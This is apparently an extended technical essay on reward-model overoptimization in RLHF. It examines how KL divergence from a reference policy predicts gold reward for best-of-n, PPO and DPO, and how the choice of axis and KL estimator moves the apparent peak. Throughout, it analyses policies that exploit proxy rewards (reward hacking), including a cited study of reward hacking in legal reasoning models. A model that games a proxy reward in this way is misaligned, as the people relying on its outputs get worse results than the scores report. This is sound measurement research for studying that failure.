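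A length limit also affects the summed KL. Truncation at a fixed length applies the same function to both policies' responses, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL between the truncated responses can't exceed the KL between the complete ones. At 0.05 nats per token, the sum can reach at most 12.8 nats with the 256-token limit of Coste and colleagues, 25.6 with the 512-token limit of Rafailov and colleagues, and 51.2 with the 1,024-token limit of Aouad and colleagues. Once most responses reach the limit, longer answers can no longer raise the measured KL.

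The KL between truncated responses is still a sensible x-axis if the gold model scores the same truncated text. Discarding unfinished responses is worse because it removes the longest ones from the average. The remaining responses no longer follow the policy's distribution, so the identity for a different sampler applies again.

### Which distribution sits at zero

The starting point for RL is usually a fine-tuned checkpoint, but descriptions of it vary. Coste and colleagues call their reference the initial, pretrained model, although they had fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations before running PPO. They probably mean the fine-tuned version. If they had used the raw pretrained model, the PPO curve would start to the right of zero, because fine-tuning had already moved the policy. Subtracting that starting value wouldn't repair the curve, since

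KL(π‖pretrained) = KL(π‖fine-tuned) + E_π[log(fine-tuned/pretrained)],

and the last term changes as the policy changes.

Studies can be hard to compare even when they clearly identify the reference checkpoint. Aouad and colleagues start from a released instruction-tuned model, while Gao and colleagues start from a model trained only to imitate demonstrations. KL measured from the released model leaves out the tuning that model had already received, so a policy at 5 nats has had much more total training than its position on the axis reflects.

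For best-of-n, KL is measured from the sampler that produced the n draws, including its temperature and any cut-off, so the formula gives zero at n = 1 whatever those settings are. If the sampler runs at a low temperature, the formula bounds the KL from that low-temperature sampler, whereas RL curves usually start from the same model at temperature 1.

The distance between these two origins can be large. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, a KL of 0.066 nats from the original distribution. Over 100 such tokens, this adds up to 6.6 nats, more than the 5.9 that the formula gives for best-of-1,000.

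Top-p has the same effect, and Coste and colleagues list top-p 0.9 for generating responses but 1.0 for PPO training. If their best-of-n draws used the listed setting, the best-of-n and PPO curves measure KL from different distributions. Top-p divides each kept token's probability by the total probability kept, which is at least 0.9, so it adds at most log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, per token and 27 nats over a 256-token answer. The real offset is probably much smaller, because many tokens are nearly certain and the kept total usually exceeds 0.9. But an average kept total of 0.97 would still add about 7.8 nats, almost as much as the whole range of their best-of-n curve.

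An experimenter can measure KL for best-of-n from the same reference model as for RL by computing the log-probability of each winning response twice, once under the sampler's actual settings and once under the full model. Adding the average difference (sampler minus full model) to the best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on the KL from the full model. This requires one extra calculation on text already generated.

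The origin can also move during a run, because some training setups regularly reset the reference policy to a recent checkpoint, as Shah and colleagues note. The logged KL drops to zero at each reset, and adding up the segments doesn't generally give the KL from the original model. In the Gaussian example, two segments of 5 nats each make a total of 20 nats if both moves are in the same direction, 10 if they are at right angles, and zero if the second reverses the first. When Gao and colleagues analyze repeated rounds of RLHF, they assume that d adds across rounds, which corresponds to the first case. An overoptimization plot needs the KL from the original checkpoint, so an experimenter who resets the reference policy has to keep that checkpoint for measurement.

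## How well KL predicts gold reward within one method

KL is most useful as an axis when every point comes from the same optimizer, reference policy and estimator. An error that multiplies every KL value by the same factor then only stretches the curve. Under these conditions, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows a simple function of d = √KL, with a different function for each optimizer:

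- best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
- RL: R = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, and α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each proxy. R rises more steeply when α is larger and falls earlier and further when β is larger. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. These gains are in standard deviations of gold reward because the gold scores have unit variance.

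Gao and colleagues found both forms by trying candidates on their data rather than deriving them. The coefficients varied smoothly with proxy size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, so an experimenter can estimate the peak gold reward for proxy sizes between those tested. In RL, a single α fits every proxy size, so β alone accounts for the advantage of larger proxies. The trends with the number of training comparisons were less regular, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

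A proxy's accuracy predicts its gold reward curve less reliably. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, and found weak evidence for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared proxies that reason before choosing the better of two stories with proxies that answer directly. The reasoning proxies agreed more often with a 32B gold evaluator on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against them reached a lower peak gold rating. With a 4B policy and a 4B proxy, the peak Elo rating was 803 for the reasoning proxy and 961 for the direct one. The two kinds of proxy also had different training objectives, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Either way, a test-set score can rank proxies in the wrong order, so α and β have to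 be estimated from optimization runs.

The curves also describe averages over many prompts, and KL can predict the average gold reward well but still be a poor predictor for any one prompt. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, best-of-n picks "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it picks a sentence about a tornado, which scores −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it picks an answer about potholes, which scores 0.55. The proxy score never falls over this range.

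### A prediction made before the data

Gao and colleagues chose the functional form for best-of-n when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. This is the best evidence that KL predicts gold reward, because they couldn't have chosen the form to fit the later results.

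The extrapolation is shorter than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, since d only rises from 2.43 to 3.16, but it is still a demanding test. Suppose the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the coefficients of the RL form are chosen so that the two curves agree at d = 1 and d = 2.43. The curves then differ by at most 0.08 up to n = 1,000. At n = 60,000, the best-of-n form gives 1.16 and is falling, while the RL form gives 1.36 and is still rising. An experimenter with data only up to 6 nats could easily pick the wrong form.

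The RL form passed a weaker test, because Gao and colleagues had already seen complete runs when they chose the logarithm. They fitted the form's coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, which tests the coefficients more than the form itself.

All the best-of-n results in this test use the uncorrected formula, log n − (n−1)/n, so the prediction is about n and doesn't depend on the true KL. Whether gold reward is also quadratic in the true d depends on how the formula's error changes with n. If the model always gives the same answer to one prompt in ten, and the formula is accurate for the others, the true average KL is 90% of the formula's value at every n. The curve then stays quadratic, with slightly larger coefficients. If the true KL levels off on some prompts between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the error grows with n and the curve's form changes.

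KL predicted the proxy reward less well than the gold reward. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory fit for the proxy scores, and their extrapolations were too low for both optimizers. For best-of-n, the scores looked roughly linear in d, but a straight line fitted badly because they curve slightly downward. The best-of-n KL formula could contribute to this curve if it overstates KL more at large n, because it would then place those points too far to the right and bend a straight line downward.

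### Policy size and the KL penalty

Two further results suggest that the relationship between KL and overoptimization holds when other details of a run change. Gao and colleagues optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12M proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. A repeat with a 3B proxy gave similar results.

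If this holds generally, an experimenter could find a safe KL with a small policy and apply it to a large one. But two policy sizes tested on one set of prompts are weak evidence for a general rule, and Gao and colleagues list the comparison among their limitations. For best-of-n, where KL is computed from n alone, the result means only that both policies peaked at about the same n.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty in RL. They trained a 1.2B policy with a 1.2B proxy under several penalty strengths and plotted gold reward against KL. The runs fell on one curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL, where it had the same gold reward as an unpenalized run at that KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

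Exponential tilting offers a partial explanation. The exact solutions for different penalty strengths all lie on a single path, so changing the penalty only changes how far along the path a policy ends up. If an unpenalized run stays near that path, its policy should be roughly the same as a penalized run's at the same KL. But penalized runs had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones at a given KL, so the policies must have been different. The penalty didn't change gold reward at a given KL, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. That is why Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in their other experiments.

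They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings an experimenter chooses, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

Other kinds of constraint do change how gold reward varies with KL. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties with a method that restricts the policy to responses the proxy can score reliably. Under the KL penalties, gold reward rose consistently only close to the reference policy, while the other method avoided overoptimization even at larger KL. A KL budget measured under one kind of constraint therefore doesn't apply to another.

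### The RL form near zero

The RL form can't be right at very small distances. Its slope is α − β − β·log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe two alternatives with a finite slope:

- d(α − β·log(1 + d)) has slope α at zero, but it extrapolated substantially worse.
- d(α − β·d^γ) also has slope α at zero, but it needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ. For small γ, this form is nearly the same as the logarithmic one over the range of the data.

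The infinite slope matters most when someone applies the formula to many small steps. Gao and colleagues use it to analyze repeated rounds of RLHF, in which fresh preference data goes into a new proxy each round. If k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps, and α and β stay the same, the formula gives

R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The extra gain, β·d·log k, has no upper limit, so according to the formula, enough rounds would reach any level of gold reward without moving the policy any farther. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum step size and leave that limit to later research.

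### Why small changes give a square root

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that reward grew roughly linearly with √KL, with about the same slope for policies of different sizes when they shared a reward model. The paper's explanation is that, for small changes in the policy, reward grows in proportion to the change while KL grows with its square, so reward grows in proportion to √KL.

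The argument can be made exact for one prompt. Write the new policy as

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (1 + ε·g(y)),

where ε is small and g says which responses become more likely and which less. Probabilities must still add up to 1, so g averages zero under the reference policy. Then:

1. KL ≈ ½·ε²·Var(g), with the variance taken under the reference policy. There is no term in ε alone, because KL is at its minimum of zero when the two policies are identical.
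2. The gain in average reward is ε·Cov(r, g), where r is the reward.
3. Eliminating ε gives gain ≈ ρ·σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference policy and ρ is the correlation between r and g.

The straight line requires ρ to be nonzero. That is a reasonable assumption when nobody has optimized the reference policy for this reward, since some small change to the policy should then increase the reward.

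The correlation ρ also helps explain why one optimizer gives a consistent curve. Two policies at the same KL can have moved in different directions, and only the part of the change that correlates with the reward raises it. Runs with the same optimizer and proxy probably move in similar directions, so they have a similar ρ for gold reward and a similar slope. Another optimizer could have a different ρ at the same KL.

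*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* infers from the roughly straight line that most of RLHF training stays within the range of small changes. That inference is doubtful. KL in those runs was typically below 100 nats, but even 10 nats can be a very large change in behavior. The paper also guesses that the line is an upper limit on reward at each KL. For rewards with a Gaussian distribution, this is correct at any KL.

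### The Gaussian bound

Aouad and colleagues give a short proof that if the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a given prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL) on that prompt.

1. Start from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

   E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)].

The inequality holds because the right-hand side minus the left equals the KL of π from the reference policy tilted by exp(f), and a KL is never negative.
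2. Setting f = t·(r − μ) for some positive number t makes the left-hand side t times the gain in reward.
3. For a normal distribution, log E_ref[exp(t·(r − μ))] = t²σ²/2, so dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + t·σ²/2.
4. This bound holds for every positive t and is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where each term equals σ√(KL/2) and their sum is σ√(2·KL).

The largest possible gain is two standard deviations at 2 nats and about 4.5 at 10 nats. Exponential tilting by the reward itself reaches this limit exactly, however far the policy moves, so a straight line in √KL doesn't show that the policy has moved only a little. Best-of-n comes close to the limit, since the best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit at the 5.91 nats given by the formula is 3.44.

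The proof uses the normal distribution only in step 3, where an upper limit is enough. Mroueh states the result for sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning rewards for which log E_ref[exp(t·(r − μ))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Bounded rewards meet this condition with a suitable σ. In the yes/no example, if "yes" earns 1 and "no" earns 0, σ is 0.5. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.1, almost exactly the bound. Raising it to 0.9 gains 0.4, against a bound of 0.43, and always saying "yes" gains 0.5, against 0.59. The bound is therefore close to the actual gain for small changes and looser for larger ones. With heavier-tailed rewards, the gain can exceed this bound, and for one family of them Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to KL.

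Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression in place of a bound. If λ is the penalty coefficient, the best policy for the penalized problem gains

λ · [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

This shows that √KL scaling isn't a general law, because the swapped KL also matters. They present it as disproving the scaling, but the older result still holds for Gaussian rewards, where the two divergences are equal and the expression reduces to σ√(2·KL).

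The bound also shows where the RL form fails near zero. Gold scores in the experiments of Gao and colleagues have unit variance, so if they are Gaussian, no policy can gain more than 1.41·d. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the RL form exceeds that limit only when d is below about 0.13, which corresponds to a KL of 0.016 nats. An error this close to the origin would be hard to see on a plot.

### From a straight line to a peak

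The bound applies to any reward, including gold reward, but it always rises with KL, so it doesn't predict a peak. Gaussian noise in the proxy doesn't produce one either. If the gold reward is Gaussian and the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, tilting by the proxy gives a gold gain of ρσ√(2·KL), where ρ is now the correlation between proxy and gold. The gain is still linear in d, but the noise reduces its slope. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, ρ is 0.71 and the gold gain is 1.0·σ·d instead of 1.41·σ·d.

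Gao and colleagues interpret α similarly, attributing the difference in slope between the proxy curve and the linear part of the gold curve to noise in the proxy. They attribute most of the β term to the proxy's mistakes getting worse as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. On this reading, β falls with proxy size because larger proxies lose less accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

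Mroueh turns the same idea into a bound for the KL-penalized optimum. The assumption is that the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL, with some constant δ. The gold gain is then at most

σ√(2·KL) − δ·KL*,

where KL* is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward at the same penalty. If the two divergences were equal, this would be a straight line in d minus a multiple of d², which is the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the result covers the penalized optimum and not best-of-n. For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that the proxy's error never exceeds a fixed size, and the resulting bound doesn't turn down at all. Theory therefore accounts for the square root much better than it accounts for the shape of the decline.

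### Direct alignment methods

Rafailov and colleagues tested the RL form on DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at three model sizes and seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. The RL form in d had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL. They measured KL on the trained policies, so this result doesn't depend on the best-of-n formula.

A quadratic in KL starts with a term proportional to d², so it can only fit a steep initial rise with the wrong shape. The local argument supports an initial rise proportional to d. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form with a free starting value, fitted about as well as the RL form. The experiment therefore supports d as the variable but doesn't show which function of d is right. Telling the two functions apart would require precise measurements. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard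 error of about 3 percentage points, and the experiment held out no points to test the fitted curves.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1B models reached much higher KL under the same penalties and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B models were less prone to it. The two findings are compatible because in direct alignment the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit proxy reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger proxy.

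The relation between KL and win rate also depended on the exact training objective. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8B model, the penalized version did worse at low KL. Runs therefore count as using one method only if they share an objective as well as an algorithm.

### More preference data

A proxy's coefficients depend on how much preference data it was trained on, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this relationship. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by training proxies of three sizes, from 0.6B to 4B parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70B gold model.

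Their prediction extends the Gaussian bound. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian gold reward, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contains no information about the others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean. Combining this limit with the KL bound gives

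gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Moving farther from the reference policy can increase gold reward until the KL reaches about log(pM). Beyond that, the data can't support further gains. The bound levels off there but doesn't fall, so it explains why optimization stops helping but not why it does harm.

In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation across ten proxies, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimizer, √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The peak therefore rises slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

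The square root is less certain than the logarithm. For the 0.6B proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two functions are almost indistinguishable over this range, since a straight line in one explains 99.8% of the variation in the other. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted better, and the difference was statistically significant.

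Because these fits use only the height of each peak, the uncorrected formula that Aouad and colleagues used for best-of-n doesn't affect them, and the experiment doesn't directly test whether gold reward rises as √KL. It supports a theory that includes the √KL bound by checking the theory's other limit, which is set by the data.

The theory's Gaussian assumption is approximate. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed toward low scores. Their shorter upper tails leave less room for improvement at a given KL than a normal distribution with the same variance would, so the line σ√(2·KL) probably overestimates the possible improvement for prompts like these.

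## How the choice of axis moves the gold-reward peak

A gold-reward curve plots the gold reward of each checkpoint, or each value of n, against a horizontal coordinate. Replacing that coordinate with another that always increases with it, such as replacing KL with √KL, moves the points horizontally but keeps them in the same order. The gold peak therefore changes position on the axis but still occurs at the same checkpoint or value of n, with the same gold reward.

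Any increasing axis can be used to find the best checkpoint in a single run. When comparing curves, applying the same increasing relabelling to all of them keeps their peaks in the same order, but a relabelling that differs between methods, prompts or runs can change that order. If two single-peaked curves start at the same gold reward, reach the same height and then fall equally far, some increasing relabelling of one will make it match the other exactly. The way each method's coordinate is computed can therefore change whether one method appears to overoptimize more slowly than another, but not which one peaks higher.

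*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, reports enough numbers to plot one GRPO run on several axes. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions replaces gold reward, and the d column gives the square root of the reported KL.

| Step | KL | d | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 0.030 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 0.044 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
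| 45 | 0.00725 | 0.085 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy falls by 0.060 between step 15 and the second checkpoint, then by 0.107 between the second and the third. The decline speeds up when plotted against steps but slows down when plotted against KL, because the second drop takes five times as much KL as the first. Against proxy reward, the first drop is almost vertical and the second is a gentle slope. Step 15 has the highest accuracy of the three checkpoints whichever axis is used. With only 84 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so none of these shapes is well established, but they differ only because of the choice of axis.

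### Where the fitted curves peak

Differentiating the two forms that Gao and colleagues fitted gives the position and height of each gold peak. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd²:

1. The slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d* = α/(2β).
2. The KL at that point is α²/(4β²).
3. Substituting d* into R gives a height of α²/(4β).

For RL, R = d(α − β·log d):

1. The slope is α − β − β·log d, which is zero at d* = exp(α/β − 1).
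2. The KL at that point is exp(2α/β − 2).
3. At the peak, α − β·log d* equals β, so the height is β·d*.

The position and height of the best-of-n peak are easy to confuse. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), but one caption in Gao et al. gives this expression as the maximum gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, and the maximum gold score is 1.25.

The table shows these best-of-n coefficients alongside invented RL coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.25.

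| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Peak on the n axis | about 1,400 | none |
| Peak on the log n axis | 7.25 | none |
| Peak on the KL axis | 6.25 nats | 16.4 nats |
| Peak on the d axis | 2.5 | 4.06 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.01 |

The RL peak is 2.6 times as far along the KL axis as the best-of-n peak, but only 1.6 times as far along the d axis. By the formula, best-of-n would need an n of about 38 million to reach the RL peak's 16.4 nats.

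*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related plot for summarization, in which keeping the top k of N samples has a coordinate of log(N/k). With k = 1 this is also the log n axis, so when N is large, a peak appears almost one nat to the right of where the best-of-n formula would put the same peak.

The axis also changes how sharp a peak looks. In the best-of-n example, gold reward stays within 10% of its maximum from n = 50 to n = 137,000. On the d axis, this range forms a symmetrical hump from 1.7 to 3.3. On a linear n axis that ends at 137,000, the peak is 1% of the way across, and the rest of the plot is a slow decline.

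Stretching the axis by a constant factor can't make the two fitted forms coincide. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the d where it peaks. At twice the d where the RL curve peaks, it still has 61% of its maximum, and it returns to zero at 2.7 times that d.

The RL peak's position is also more sensitive to fitting errors than the best-of-n peak's, because it depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β by 4%, from 0.25 to 0.24, moves the RL peak from 16.4 to 20.1 nats and raises its height by 6%. The same percentage reduction in the best-of-n example moves that peak from 6.25 to 6.8 nats. So fitted coefficients predict the height of an RL peak more reliably than its position.

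### Best-of-n and RL on two axes

Gao and colleagues found that RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to gain gold reward and to overoptimize. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only as log n, while each RL update builds on the previous one. In the September 2026 edition of the RLHF textbook, Lambert still describes PPO as using much more KL than best-of-n.

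Gao and colleagues found that RL and best-of-n looked much more alike with proxy reward on the horizontal axis than with KL. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward. Changing the horizontal axis doesn't change the height of a peak, so RL's peak is also higher on the KL axis. The early gap is specific to the proxy axis because it compares the methods at equal proxy reward.

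The invented coefficients show how peaks can be far apart on one axis and together on another. Proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d for both methods. Suppose it rises by 1.2 per unit of d under best-of-n and by 0.74 under RL. Both gold peaks are then at a proxy reward of 3.0, although their KLs are 6.25 and 16.4 nats. (In this example best-of-n has the higher peak, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues observed.)

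Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, and PPO probably makes many such changes.

PPO's extra KL comes from the way it searches, not from the RL objective itself. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that for each KL budget, the exponentially tilted policy is the only one with the highest expected reward, and that any policy within the budget with nearly as much reward must be close to it in KL. The paper uses this result to show that best-of-n comes close to the tilted policy, as in the earlier example with Gaussian rewards. An RL run that solved its penalized problem exactly would therefore need no more KL than best-of-n for the same proxy reward.

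In the RL runs of Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty gave more proxy reward at a given KL, which narrowed the gap with best-of-n but came nowhere near closing it. LawrenceC pointed out in a comment on Buck's 2022 forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that at equal proxy reward the RL policy has a much larger KL than best-of-n. Another commenter, davidad, replied that this isn't the case when training includes a penalty on KL from the starting model, but later withdrew endorsement of that reply. LawrenceC answered that the penalized runs of Gao and colleagues still had a much larger KL than best-of-n at the same proxy reward.

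The same runs share one gold-reward curve on the KL axis whatever their penalty, but on the proxy axis the extra proxy reward of the penalized runs moves their curves to the right. This is a weakness of the proxy axis, although it does bring the best-of-n and RL curves together.

Equal proxy reward doesn't guarantee equal gold reward either. In the same thread, Erik Jenner gave an example with two correlated Gaussian variables. Suppose they are the proxy and gold rewards, each with unit variance, and their correlation is 0.7. Picking the best of 1,000 draws by proxy reward raises the proxy by 3.24 on average and the gold reward by 2.27. Training could instead raise the average proxy reward by the same 3.24 without changing the average gold reward. The trained policy's KL would be 10.3 nats, against at most 5.91 for best-of-n, so in this example the larger KL is a sign that optimization has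 broken the correlation between proxy and gold.

Jenner wasn't sure what changes RLHF makes in practice, and the similar curves Gao and colleagues found suggest that PPO did nothing this extreme in their setup. Still, the example shows why a match between two methods on the proxy axis is an experimental finding that can't be assumed to hold for a third.

The proxy axis needs no KL estimator or formula, because an experimenter only has to average the scores that the optimizer already uses. However, its units are specific to each proxy. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores after the experiments to match the gold model's degree of confidence on a validation set, and a different rescaling would move the peaks of different proxies by different amounts. If the proxy is a pass/fail check, the average score also can't exceed 1, so the axis ends there even if the policy keeps changing.

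### Step count

RL papers often plot reward against training steps, which require no extra computation to measure. In runs without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. The reward curve therefore has nearly the same shape on both axes.

One would expect quadratic growth if successive updates push the policy in about the same direction. Suppose each update on its own would move the policy by 0.01 in d, or 0.0001 nats. In the Gaussian example used earlier for KL estimators, 406 updates in the same direction add up to a d of 4.06 and a KL of 16.4 nats, the RL peak in the table. If each update were at right angles to all the others, their KLs would add instead, for a total of only 0.04 nats.

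Checkpoints saved at regular step intervals are therefore unevenly spaced in KL. At that rate, saving the model every 100 steps gives points at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. The checkpoint nearest the peak is at 16 nats and its neighbors are at 9 and 25, which limits how precisely the experiment can locate the peak in KL.

The conversion factor from steps to d differs between runs. Gao and colleagues' 6B policy peaked at almost the same KL as their 1.2B policy but moved less per step, so its peak comes later on a step axis. A reader of that plot could wrongly conclude that larger policies are less prone to overoptimization, when the 6B policy only moved more slowly.

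The learning rate and the task can change the factor much more. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of language models that reuse their layers in a loop, reports a successful RL run on grade-school math in which KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084. A run on harder math problems reached only 0.003. Four other runs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, were still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from RL post-training, says that when a policy drifts too far from its reference, its held-out score typically falls over steps 100 to 300. The policies trained at the low learning rate had barely moved by then, so a warning stated in steps would not have applied to them.

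Once a KL penalty takes effect, steps and d also stop increasing together within a run. KL levels off while the step count keeps rising, so the later part of training appears as a long plateau on a step axis and as almost a single point on a KL axis.

### Errors in the KL coordinate

The best-of-n formula is an upper bound on KL, so the true best-of-n curve lies to the left of the plotted one, at the same heights. Beirami and colleagues conclude that published comparisons based on the formula are conservative, since the actual trade-off between reward and KL is at least as good as reported. In their fair-coin example, best-of-10 beats the reference policy almost 75% of the time, counting ties as half a win, at about half the KL that the formula gives. If the RL estimates are accurate, correcting the KL for best-of-n can therefore only increase RL's disadvantage on that axis.

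Calling the formula "conservative" can mislead when the vertical axis is gold reward, because correcting an overestimate of KL makes best-of-n look better before the peak and worse after it. Suppose the true KL is 90% of the formula's value at every n. The best-of-n peak in the example moves from 6.25 to 5.6 nats, and its height stays at 1.25. At a true KL of 4 nats, gold reward is 1.22, slightly above the 1.20 on the uncorrected curve. At 10 nats it is 1.11, below the uncorrected 1.16, because the decline has also shifted left. The correction can't lower the best gold reward available within a given KL budget.

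The leftward shift also varies along the curve, because the formula's error depends on the prompt and on n. Suppose the top-ranked response has a probability of 1 in 20 on half the prompts, which caps their true KL at 3.0 nats, and the formula is accurate on the rest. The average KL at the peak is then 4.6 nats, compared with 6.25 from the formula. At n = 60,000, it is 6.5 nats, compared with 10.0. Gold reward therefore falls over 1.9 nats rather than 3.75, so overoptimization looks about twice as steep on the corrected axis.

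The error also depends on the proxy. If the gold rewards for two proxies peak at the same n, the peaks always have the same KL value under the formula, but their true KL values may differ.

In RL, the choice of estimator can move the peak much farther than this. The bias of whole-response k2, described earlier, would put the example's RL peak at about 152 instead of 16.4.

Unlike bias, random error in the KL estimate isn't an increasing relabelling of the axis, so it can put checkpoints in the wrong order. With k1 and 512 responses, the standard error at 16.4 nats is about 0.25 nats in the Gaussian example, which would rarely reorder checkpoints that are several nats apart. Noise in the gold reward is a bigger problem because the curve is so flat near its peak. If individual gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 512 responses has a standard error of 0.044. In the RL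 example, every checkpoint between about 8.5 and 28 nats is within 0.044 of the maximum.

Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts removes part of that noise, and fitting a curve through all the checkpoints uses the data better than picking the highest-scoring one. The highest of several noisy averages also tends to overstate the height of the true peak. Even so, an experiment of ordinary size can estimate the height of a peak far more precisely than its position. For best-of-n, an uncertainty of only 0.02 in gold reward means the peak could be anywhere from n = 320 to n = 7,600.

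Results also vary between training runs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model with DPO under eight random seeds, and the final KL ranged from 0.071 to 0.093 nats per token, a difference of up to 31% for the same number of steps. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted reward model scores against final KL for runs with different penalties. The scores didn't rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training. In a plot where each point is a separate run, a dip after the highest point could have the same cause, and distinguishing it from overoptimization requires repeated runs.

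### When KL falls during training

Everything so far assumes that KL increases throughout training. Gao and colleagues found this approximately true in their runs, but a penalized run can overshoot the KL at which the penalty balances the reward and then move back toward the reference policy.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary RLHF with a method that uses the reward model's attention weights to spread the reward over the tokens of a response. The paper plots each policy's reward against its KL over the course of training. With the new method, reward and KL both rose fairly steadily. With ordinary RLHF, KL rose too far and then fell as training converged, so the curve doubled back. The plot shows the reward being optimized, not the gold reward, so it doesn't locate a gold peak, but a gold-reward curve from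 such a run would fold back in the same way.

On the folded part of the plot, one KL value corresponds to two policies. Suppose a run passes 8 nats with a gold reward of 0.7, climbs to 12 nats, and returns to 8 nats with a gold reward of 1.0. A report that gold reward peaks at 8 nats would be correct, but anyone who used it to stop a similar run would stop the first time KL reached 8 nats and get the worse policy. A rule that stops training at 10 nats would also end the run while KL was still rising, before the run had settled. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem with early stopping at a target KL.

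When KL rises and then falls during a run, fitting a single curve to gold reward against KL averages the two phases, and sorting the checkpoints by KL mixes them together. Joining the points in training order keeps the reversal visible. Labelling a few points with their step counts shows which of two policies at the same KL came later.

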